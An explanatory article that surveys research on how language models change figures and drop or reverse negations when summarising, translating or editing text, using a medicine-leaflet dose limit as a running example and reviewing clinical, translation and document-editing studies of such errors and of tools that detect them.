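# Changed Numbers and Reversed Negations in Text Rewritten by Language Models, and How to Detect Them

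## What counts as a numerical or a negation error in a rewritten text?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use them to write new text and to rework existing text, for example to summarise a report, simplify a leaflet, paraphrase a paragraph, translate a contract or edit a letter. Reworking a text in this way is called text transformation, and the output should keep the meaning of the original. The output usually reads well, but occasionally a number has changed or a "not" has disappeared, and the grammar and style show no sign of the change.

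Suppose a medicine leaflet says "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees," and someone asks a model to simplify that sentence. The original sentence is the source, the text that the model has to transform. The model might write "The most you can give in 24 hours is 5 mg, unless a doctor agrees." This output is the candidate, the text that needs checking. A reference is a trusted version, usually written by a human, such as a pharmacist's "Give 5 mg at most in any 24 hours, or more if a doctor agrees."

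A candidate is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Unsupported content is a hallucination, even if it is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of model-written summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage. Similarly, if the leaflet has a misprint and the safe limit is really 4 mg, a candidate with "4 mg" is still unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information from the source (such as by losing a "not"), from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it (such as an invented expiry date).

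An omission is an error only when it changes the meaning of what remains. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes rephrasing and simplification as tasks whose output preserves all or part of the information in the source, and a summary has to drop most of it. But omitting the negation from the leaflet's instruction produces "Give more than 5 mg in 24 hours", which uses only the leaflet's words and means the opposite.

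### Errors in figures

A numerical error is a quantity, date, unit or magnitude in the candidate that the source neither states nor implies. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023), a program that extracts quantities from text, splits each quantity into four parts: the value, the unit, a modifier such as "roughly" or "more than", and the concept, which is what the figure measures. In the leaflet these are 5, milligrams, "not more than" and the dose. Any one part can be wrong while the other three are correct. CQE excludes dates, but a date can change in the same way.

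| Numerical error | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Do not give more than 8 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | The limit is too high. |
| Shifted decimal or scale | Do not give more than 50 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | The limit is ten times too high. "Million" for "billion" is the same slip. |
| Wrong unit | Do not give more than 5 ml in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | A volume has replaced a weight. |
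| Wrong date | Use by June 2028. (The leaflet has "Use by June 2027".) | The medicine appears to keep for another year. |
| Right figure, wrong thing | Do not give more than 24 mg in 5 hours unless a doctor agrees. | The two figures have changed places. |
| Lost qualifier | Give 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees to more. | An upper limit has become a fixed dose. |

Human writers make most of these errors too. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. In 29 of them a value was wrong but had the right number of digits, in 24 a date was wrong, in 15 the number of digits was wrong ("two tons" for "20 thousand tons") and in 11 the unit or period was wrong ("per barrel" for "per gallon"). They found almost no errors of scale or unit among 620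 wrong answers in two collections of model hallucinations. But those were answers to questions, so they are weak evidence about rewriting, where a model may have to convert a figure and can get the scale wrong. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a test of whether models give the same answer when a quantity appears in a different form, Mistral Small 4 made 301 errors on questions with converted units, and 265 of those answers were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The questions came from only four templates, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

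The distinction between a unit error and a scale error varies by author. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, counts a unit error only where the two units measure different kinds of thing. One of Zhang's examples is a summary that changes a drug concentration from 12 nM (nanomolar, a count of molecules per volume) to 12 mg/mL, a weight per volume. Under that rule, "5 ml" in the leaflet is a unit error, while "5 g" is a scale error because grams and milligrams both measure weight and differ only in size.

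A correct number attached to the wrong thing is harder to detect, since every number in the rewritten text also occurs in the source. *CHI*, a score for the faithfulness of summaries (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026), therefore pairs each number with the noun phrase it belongs to, so that $4.2 billion as the price of a company does not match $4.2 billion as its yearly revenue. Software that reads charts can make the same error. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of such software, includes a case in which two axis labels are swapped, so all the values under them have the wrong name.

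### Errors in negation

A negation error occurs when a rewrite reverses the truth value of a statement by dropping, adding or misplacing a negation, or by replacing a word with its opposite. An instruction like the one in the leaflet is neither true nor false, but it implies a statement that can be, namely that more than 5 mg is not allowed without a doctor's agreement.

Linguists distinguish the cue, the word or prefix that negates, from its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests models on finding each. In the leaflet, the cue is "not" and the scope is "give more than 5 mg in 24 hours".

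| Negation error | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "not" | Give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | The warning has become an order to exceed the limit. |
| Added "not" | Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor does not agree. | A doctor's refusal now permits the higher dose. |
| Wrong scope | No patients need the full dose. (The leaflet has "Not all patients need the full dose".) | Patients who do need it appear not to. |
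| Antonym | Do not give less than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | The upper limit has become a lower limit. |
| Lost exception | Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours. | A patient whose doctor has agreed to more can no longer have it. |

Translation systems have produced several of these. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, examined entries to the 2018 and 2019 rounds of a yearly translation contest. A Turkish sentence meant "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." The best system translated it as a statement that people who cannot take criticism are candidates for office. In a Lithuanian example, a lawyer's request to overturn a verdict of not guilty became a request to lift a conviction. A reader without the source would accept that version because it is plausible and has no misplaced "not". Tang, Rönchen and colleagues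 (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, found that omission was the most significant negation error in translation systems of that period.

A scope error changes how much of a statement a negation applies to. For example, "Not all patients need the full dose" leaves open that some do, while "No patients need the full dose" makes the much stronger claim that not one of them does. Writers of test questions must also avoid this error, and the grading instructions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) require a negation to apply to the entire proposition, not just part of it.

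A sentence can also express negation without "not". Hossain and colleagues point to prefixes, as in "unhappy", and to verbs such as "lack". Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, define the error as a negation that the system adds or removes "with or without an explicit negation word". They put negation errors in the same class as reversed sentiment, and errors in numbers, times, units and dates in another.

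Other typologies classify these errors differently, which makes results hard to combine across studies. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists "number error", "quantity error", "temporal error" and "negation error" among the names used in earlier studies. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) sorts errors by which part of the statement is wrong, such as the predicate (roughly, the verb), the people and things involved, or the circumstances. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024), which merges several datasets into one scheme, counts negation errors as predicate errors, so a count of predicate errors does not show how many negations a model lost. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies misreported scientific findings, with one class for altered figures and another, named "Opposite",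 for reversed meaning. Writing "less than" for "more than" would fit "Opposite", but Zhang counts it as a relation error, along with a change from 24 to 48 hours.

Losing a hedge is a related error. In the work of Belem and colleagues, a model changes a statement that a finding "may" have a particular cause into a statement that it does. The rewritten text is then too certain, but this is not a numerical or negation error because no number has changed and no statement has been reversed.

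### Changes that look like errors and are not

A good rewrite often contains a figure that appears nowhere in the source. Katwe and colleagues accept a figure in any of four cases:

- the number is the same in another notation, such as "2.5K" for "2,500";
- the number differs by no more than 5%, such as "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000;
- the number follows by arithmetic, as when quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion become a half-year of $2.5 billion;
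- the date follows from the calendar, as when "last Tuesday" becomes a full date.

A correct unit conversion is also not an error. Writing the leaflet's limit as "0.005 g" is clumsy but correct. Zhang treats 95 °C and 368.15 K as the same temperature and allows a difference of 1%.

The choice between a 1% and a 5% tolerance matters more for some figures than for others. Rounding the size of a crowd in a summary is harmless. But if the leaflet's limit were 4.8 mg, a candidate with "5 mg" would pass the 5% test, and a reader who followed it could exceed the limit. Rounding a limit upwards is arguably an error, however small the change. Even replacing "24 hours" with "a day" is not quite safe, because a reader could give 5 mg late on Monday and another 5 mg early on Tuesday.

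A rewrite can also change the form of a negation without changing its meaning. "The drug failed to reduce pain" reports the same result as "The drug did not reduce pain". "The most you can give in 24 hours is 5 mg" has no negative word but keeps the leaflet's meaning. Hossain and colleagues give a Spanish sentence that can translate as either "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or "The thief only worried when the police arrived". Tang and colleagues found that such rephrasing is common in the training examples for translation systems.

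Every checker has to distinguish these changes from real errors, and it can fail in two ways. It can accept a candidate whose meaning has changed (a false approval) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) notes that missed fabrications can harm users and institutions, while false alarms use up human reviewers' limited time. A program that only tests whether each number in the candidate also occurs in the source will make both mistakes, rejecting "0.005 g" and accepting "24 mg in 5 hours".

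More capable checkers have also mistaken equivalent quantities for errors. Zhang trained a classifier to recognise errors in scientific quantities, and it correctly passed 96.7% of a set of accurate restatements. When Zhang converted their quantities to equivalent units, it passed only 36.5%. Adding conversions to the training data raised that figure to 98.2%, which suggests that the weakness lay in the training examples rather than the method. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models' accuracy also differed sharply depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not".

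### How checkers handle text, and how researchers test them

Before processing a text, a language model splits it into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word or number. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have single tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Under one scheme in *TokEval* (2026), "1234567" becomes "1", "234" and "567".

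The model then computes a contextual embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token in its particular sentence. The 5 in "5 mg" therefore gets a different list from the 5 in "5 hours". Similarity metrics such as BERTScore compare the embeddings of two texts to score how alike the texts are.

To test a checker, researchers need candidates whose errors they already know, so they often plant an error in a correct text. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a program that adds or deletes negations by rule, so that "I will be there" becomes "I won't be there". They paired the negated sentences with sound paraphrases so that they could measure false alarms as well as false approvals. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, had GPT-4o put one error into each of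 a set of German translations and change nothing else. *LongNovel* (2026) instructs a model to do the same to summaries of novels, for instance by changing 60 minutes to one minute. For *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), two translation experts wrote the errors, including 150 with a changed number and 150 with a changed negation. However, a checker may do well on planted errors and worse on the errors that models make unprompted, which can be less tidy.

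A checker can compare the candidate with a reference or with the source. A reference is often short and in the same language as the candidate, so the comparison is easy. But somebody has to write the reference, it is only one of many good versions, and it may be wrong. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) found that human-written reference summaries contained at least as many hallucinations as GPT-4's summaries. A checker that relies on the reference counts a repeated mistake in the candidate's favour. The score of Katwe and colleagues has this flaw because it gives credit for a figure that the candidate shares with the reference, even if the source does not contain it.

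Comparing the rewritten text with its source avoids the problem, and it is the only direct way to judge faithfulness. A version of the translation-quality typology MQM, posted on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, defines accuracy as something an assessor can judge only by relating the translation to its source. Researchers also use entailment models for this comparison. These are classifiers that label one text as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. This comparison is the harder one to make, because the source may be a hundred pages long or in another language, and the relevant sentence may be anywhere in it.

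## Why is one wrong figure or lost "not" so dangerous?

Most small slips in a text do little damage. A reader who sees "Do not giv more than 5 mg" still knows what to do, because the rest of the word shows which letter is missing. But every string of digits is a valid number, so "50 mg" looks as correct as "5 mg". A lost "Do not" is also hard to notice, because "Give more than 5 mg" is still a complete, grammatical sentence.

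The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Replacing "give" with "administer" and "agrees" with "gives permission" changes more of the leaflet's text than dropping "Do not", but it keeps the meaning the same. Chopra and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 1,000 translated sentences, half of them with a planted error, for how obvious and how severe any error was. The two ratings were largely unrelated, so an error that is hard to spot can still be severe. But the ratings came from a model, and the top mark for severity was labelled "critical inversion", so they aren't independent evidence that reversals are the worst errors.

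A modest change in a value can do more harm than an absurd one because readers are less likely to notice it. A pharmacist who knows the medicine would probably query 50 mg but might accept 8 mg. If the sentence is also fluent, nothing prompts the reader to check the source, as an awkward phrase might.

Figures and negations are often the parts of a text that people act on. A nurse acts on the dose, a buyer on the price, a doctor on whether the patient has an allergy, and a prison on whether the verdict was "guilty" or "not guilty". *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, notes that one incorrect cognitive test score could change the stage of disease a doctor assigns to a patient. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested summaries of reports on stroke treatment, describes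 a case in which a model recorded a successful operation as unsuccessful.

Finally, a reader can seldom work out the original from the rest of the text. If a summary gives two quarterly figures and their total, a reader can catch a wrong total by adding them. But the leaflet states its limit only once, and nothing else in it depends on that number. Even when another sentence conflicts with the error, the reader can tell only that one of the two is wrong.

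This argument is weaker where somebody checks the text against its source. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed them, and the least experienced did not. But *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier findings that physicians do not reliably catch transcription errors, and says fatigue may make them miss more as they review more notes. A patient with a simplified leaflet usually has no source to check it against.

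### Critical errors in translation

Translation researchers have treated these errors as a separate class since at least 2021, when WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, ran a contest for systems that detect critical errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, describes critical errors as changes in meaning that have health, safety, legal or financial consequences, and gives a removed negation and a wrong number as examples. Chopra and colleagues list the contest's categories as toxicity, safety, named entities, negation and numbers.

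The English–German data came from Wikipedia comments. Three people labelled each translation, and by majority vote about 28% of the training examples had a critical error. But the published data do not consistently give each error's category, so they can't be used to count how many negations or numbers the translation systems got wrong. The categories are evidence of what the organisers considered critical, not of how much harm each type of error does.

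The contest also showed that critical errors are hard to detect. The best system for English to German reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, later trained GPT-4o-mini on about 170,000 labelled translations. The model reached 0.51 on the contest's 2021 data and 0.94 on their own set of planted errors. They attribute the difference to subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 data, although inconsistent labels may also have contributed. Scores from WMT's similar 2022 task are not comparable with those from 2021 because the subject matter and labelling differed.

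### Reversed statements in clinical notes

Medicine offers more direct evidence about harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. They recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each note. The two doctors compared the note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team classed a hallucination as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

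The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major.

| Type of hallucination | What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added information that is not in the transcript | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | Negated a clinically relevant fact | 56 (30%) |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | Supplied a cause that the transcript does not support | 20 (10%) |

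Negation errors appeared about once every 230 sentences, or once every eight notes. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most concerning type of error. They contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and most were in the plan, the part of a note that often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient. A reader without the full consultation may struggle to tell which version is true.

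However, the study does not show that negations were more harmful than the other types. It reports severity by type only in charts, and the text gives no count of major negations. The 44% figure covers all four types together.

The negation category also includes errors other than a dropped, added or misplaced "not". In one example, a patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note included "No other significant symptoms." The model had written a false general denial rather than reversing a particular sentence. An invented negative finding could also count as a fabrication, as when a note ruled out joint stiffness although the consultation had covered only the neck.

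The study has no separate category for wrong figures. One note recorded that a patient's cough had started two weeks earlier, when it had lasted more than three weeks. The researchers classed this as a minor contextual error. Other wrong durations or doses may be counted under any category in the table, so the study gives no rate for numerical errors.

The overall rate of 1.47% also combines results from good and bad methods. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This method produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, including 25 of the 84 major ones, and the researchers judged it too poor to take further. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more major hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's notes with one of the better prompts.

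The study tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells note-taking software to doctors. *CREOLA*, the company's account of the study for customers, acknowledges that models have improved since and probably make fewer errors now. Error rates may also be quite different in other tasks, such as document editing. But an error that reverses the record of a patient's allergy is just as serious when a better model makes it.

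### A prompt that asked for negations and quantities

Asgari and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by rewriting the prompt. In one version, they told the model to "Include ALL important negations in the relevant sections" and to "Preserve quantities if mentioned in the text". Compared with an earlier prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74. In a preprint of the study, they add that minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7, so total hallucinations fell only from 9 to 8.

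The improvement cannot be attributed to these two instructions, because the new prompt also used a different note template, let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown", set a fixed format for medicines and required an entry on drug allergies. With only 25 notes for each prompt, the fall from 4 to 1 could also be chance.

Judging by its example, "the patient has no fever", the instruction on negations is meant to make the model record negative findings that it might otherwise leave out. It does not require the model to check for reversed statements. To measure the effect of either instruction, the researchers would have needed to add it on its own and count the reversed statements or changed figures before and after.

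### Omissions are more common

The doctors in the same study also looked for relevant information missing from the notes. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), about nine times the number of hallucinations. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 1.47% for hallucinations is a share of the sentences in the notes.

Hallucinations were major 44% of the time, compared with 16.7% for omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, against 84 hallucinations. A hospital that wanted to prevent as many serious errors as possible would have reason to start with omissions.

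Physicians have also complained about omissions more than about hallucinations. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from 10 physicians on 147 summaries of patients' earlier notes. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. In one of those five cases, the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note had "severe". That error could have led to the wrong treatment, even though it changed only a word of degree and not a figure or a "not".

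Those numbers count only the problems that physicians noticed, which may be a small part of the total. The tool was also limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, so it sometimes had to leave out whole notes. Kahl and colleagues argue that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, and *For the record* explains that the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions therefore lack a visible cue, just as wrong figures and lost negations do.

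A reader can still notice that a fact is missing and ask about it, but has less reason to question a wrong one. If a note has no entry for allergies, a careful doctor can ask the patient. If the note has "no allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, the doctor has less reason to ask. The same applies to a missing dose and a wrong one. But a reader won't know to ask about an omission they have no reason to suspect, such as a warning left out of a summary.

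### Average harm and worst-case harm

The danger of an error depends on its severity as well as its frequency. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and reviewers checked the summaries for omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies. An inaccuracy was information that was not factual or that the original note contradicted. An emergency physician then rated every error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

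| Error | Number of errors | Average potential harm | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | All below 4 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | One error at 6 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | Two errors at 4 |

The errors had an average score of 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no potential for harm and 1 means potential for mild distress or inconvenience. In this scheme, a changed figure or reversed finding would normally count as an inaccuracy, because the original note contains the correct version. Inaccuracies had the highest average, but only slightly, and ten errors are too few to rank the types with confidence.

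At least two of the ten were reversals. One summary reported a positive result on a bedside eye-movement test that doctors use to look for a stroke, when the result was negative. Another reported a pelvic scan as normal when it was not. Neither scored 4 or more. The highest score went to a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The most serious error involving a figure was GPT-4's omission of a patient's eye pressure measurement, one of two omissions that scored 4.

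These results are evidence against the idea that a reversed statement is usually dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because a sample with ten inaccuracies will probably not include an error that occurs once in several thousand notes. They are also one physician's estimates of potential harm. TORTUS describes the ratings in its study as a worst-case scenario in which no clinician corrects the note, and the physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* rated each error on the same assumption. All of these ratings estimate what could happen to patients and do not record what did happen.

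Combining frequency and severity in one score can also hide the worst case. Asgari and colleagues use a table they adapted from medical device rules to turn an error's likelihood and consequence into a risk score from 1 to 5. An error with a very low likelihood, around 1% or less, that could kill one patient gets a 2, the same score as an error with a high likelihood that could cause one patient a minor injury with a quick recovery.

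The number of readers matters too, because a clinical note concerns one patient while a simplified or translated leaflet may reach thousands. In the same table, an error that could kill more than one person is rated catastrophic and has a risk score of 3 even when its likelihood is very low. If the leaflet's limit changes from 5 mg to 50 mg before printing, every copy will have the wrong dose.

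## How often do models make these errors, and what causes them?

The error rate depends on the task, the model and what researchers count as an error. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, GPT-4 negated a relevant fact about once every eight notes, but that was a 2023 model turning conversations into notes. Studies of editing and summarising from 2026 found that models often damage a text while rewriting it. These studies did not measure changed numbers and lost negations separately from other damage, so they give only a rough idea of how common these errors are.

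### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well a document survives repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and Python code. Each set has 5 to 10 editing tasks that a user might give a model.

Every task is a pair of edits, and the second edit undoes the first. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison. Each edit happens in a new session. Laban explained in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models do not know whether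 an edit is a forward or a backward step. In the main experiment, 19 models each made 20 edits (10 round trips) to every set of documents.

A program scores the result by splitting the original and final documents into fields and comparing them. In a recipe, the fields include the name, quantity and unit of each ingredient. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

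| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss within 2 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

Scores are out of 100, and a sudden large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of about 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50.

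The 25 points that Laban and colleagues describe as 25% of the documents' content come from a weighted score, so they do not mean that a quarter of the words or figures were wrong. In a recipe, the ingredients make up 40% of the score, the steps 40% and the tips 20%, and one badly wrong quantity can lower the total a lot.

The score also covers all damage to the document, including missing entries, duplicated entries and broken formatting. A lost "not" lowers it only if the program for that type of document compares sentences closely enough to detect the change. The 25% is therefore not a rate of numerical or negation errors.

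For every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from a few sudden, large losses, while other round trips left the document almost intact. A user who finds no mistakes in the first few edits therefore has little assurance about the next one.

The test is also harder than much everyday editing. The model had to restructure documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, alongside 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary files. The scores after two edits are much higher, and are more relevant to someone who wants a single edit. Because every edit has to be reversible, the benchmark leaves out summarising and most rewriting for style, so it doesn't measure how often a model would change the dose in a simplified leaflet. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the aim as developing ways to evaluate long delegated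 tasks, which is different from estimating how often errors occur in ordinary use.

The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. There appear to be no published scores for models released since the study, but the best of those models probably do less damage.

### Altered content and missing content

Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from deleted content. In 38 of the 52 fields, they counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after editing. For example, if a recipe starts with ten ingredients, ends with nine and scores 70 out of 100, they attribute 10 of the 30 lost points to the missing ingredient and the other 20 to content that is present but wrong.

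Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss in GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Better models lost less overall, but a larger share of their loss came from altered rather than missing content. Altered content is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

The method can misclassify errors. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same, so the method classes the whole error as alteration. In a separate analysis, Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o, a much smaller difference between strong and weak models than the first method found. One of their 11 labels covered mathematical errors, but none covered reversed statements.

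### General-purpose scores missed much of the damage

Writing a separate program for each of 52 types of document takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general method could replace these programs. They scored 9,851 edited documents using character changes, word overlap, embeddings, BERTScore and two language-model judges. They then measured how closely each method's ranking of the documents matched the ranking from their own scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

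GPT 5.4, asked to rate how similar in meaning the two versions were, did best, with a correlation of 0.63. But many of the documents were easy to judge because the model that rewrote them had cut them short. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.47.

Squaring that figure shows that the judge explained about 22% of the variation. Laban and colleagues state that the general methods explained at most 25%, but this applies only to documents that kept their length. On the full sample, the judge explained about 40%. The 22% figure is more relevant to a changed dose or a lost "not", since neither changes the length much.

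Embeddings and language-model judges tended to give damaged documents high scores because the documents still looked similar to the originals, while word overlap and character counts tended to give harmless rewording low scores.

BERTScore did worst on the documents that had kept their length, with a correlation of 0.28. However, it could process only the first 512 tokens, which left out most of a typical document. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how it would score a single sentence with a changed figure.

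This comparison assumes that the 52 programs' scores are correct. Laban and colleagues tested the programs by removing parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion, but acknowledge that the programs miss some errors. Where a program and the judge disagreed, the judge may sometimes have been correct.

### A reversal in a grammar-only edit

A user worried about such damage might ask for lighter edits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise each essay under five instructions, including one to correct the grammar without changing the content, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

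In one grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. It also dropped the word "perhaps". Both versions contain "do not outweigh", so a program that only checked for a missing "not" would miss the reversal.

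Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their argument, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. Their main measure of meaning was more general. They used a small model to turn each essay into an embedding, then reduced the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional chart. They used the distance between an essay's points before and after revision to measure how much its meaning had changed.

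The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked to correct only grammar. A grammar correction should have moved the essays less than the students' revisions did, because the students had been free to change their arguments.

But distance on this chart doesn't directly measure faithfulness. An essay can move because its vocabulary became more formal, even if its claims are all the same, and it may hardly move when one sentence is reversed. The results are therefore better evidence that the models rewrote too much than that they reversed the students' arguments.

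The prompts may also have encouraged changes of content. They included an expert's feedback on the essay, which could contain advice on its claims and evidence. Such advice conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues report that feedback made the models' revisions less alike, so it probably does not explain the overall pattern, but it could explain some changes to individual arguments.

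### Memorised figures that override the source

These studies measured errors but mostly did not test what caused them. Researchers have proposed four causes. Experiments on rewriting support two of them, long inputs and figures that the model memorised in training. There is less direct evidence for the other two, the way models split numbers into tokens and their weak handling of negation.

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested how fine-tuning, which is extra training for a specialist field, affects the figures in a model's summaries. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same type of writing plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. Each version then summarised 240 financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from annual reports filed by US companies.

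Li and Liu sorted invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

- **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by searching for currency symbols next to numbers.
- **Covert-explicit:** an amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract the number and look for it in the source.
- **Covert-implicit:** a claim that implies a quantity without giving one, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Detecting it requires some understanding of the sentence.

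The table shows the share of summaries that their program flagged at each level.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Extra training examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial writing, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Writing, concepts and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

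The abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the detailed count is 218 of 240 summaries, or 90.8%. The original model's 5.4% is also uncertain. Li and Liu count 15 flagged summaries, or 6.3%, and attribute 14 to false alarms, in which the program flagged amounts the model had copied correctly. The original model therefore invented almost no currency amounts.

The other two levels are less reliable. Two people checked a sample of the outputs and found that the program had missed 1.1% of the overt inventions but almost half of the covert ones. Most of the original model's covert-implicit cases were accurate paraphrases that the program had wrongly flagged.

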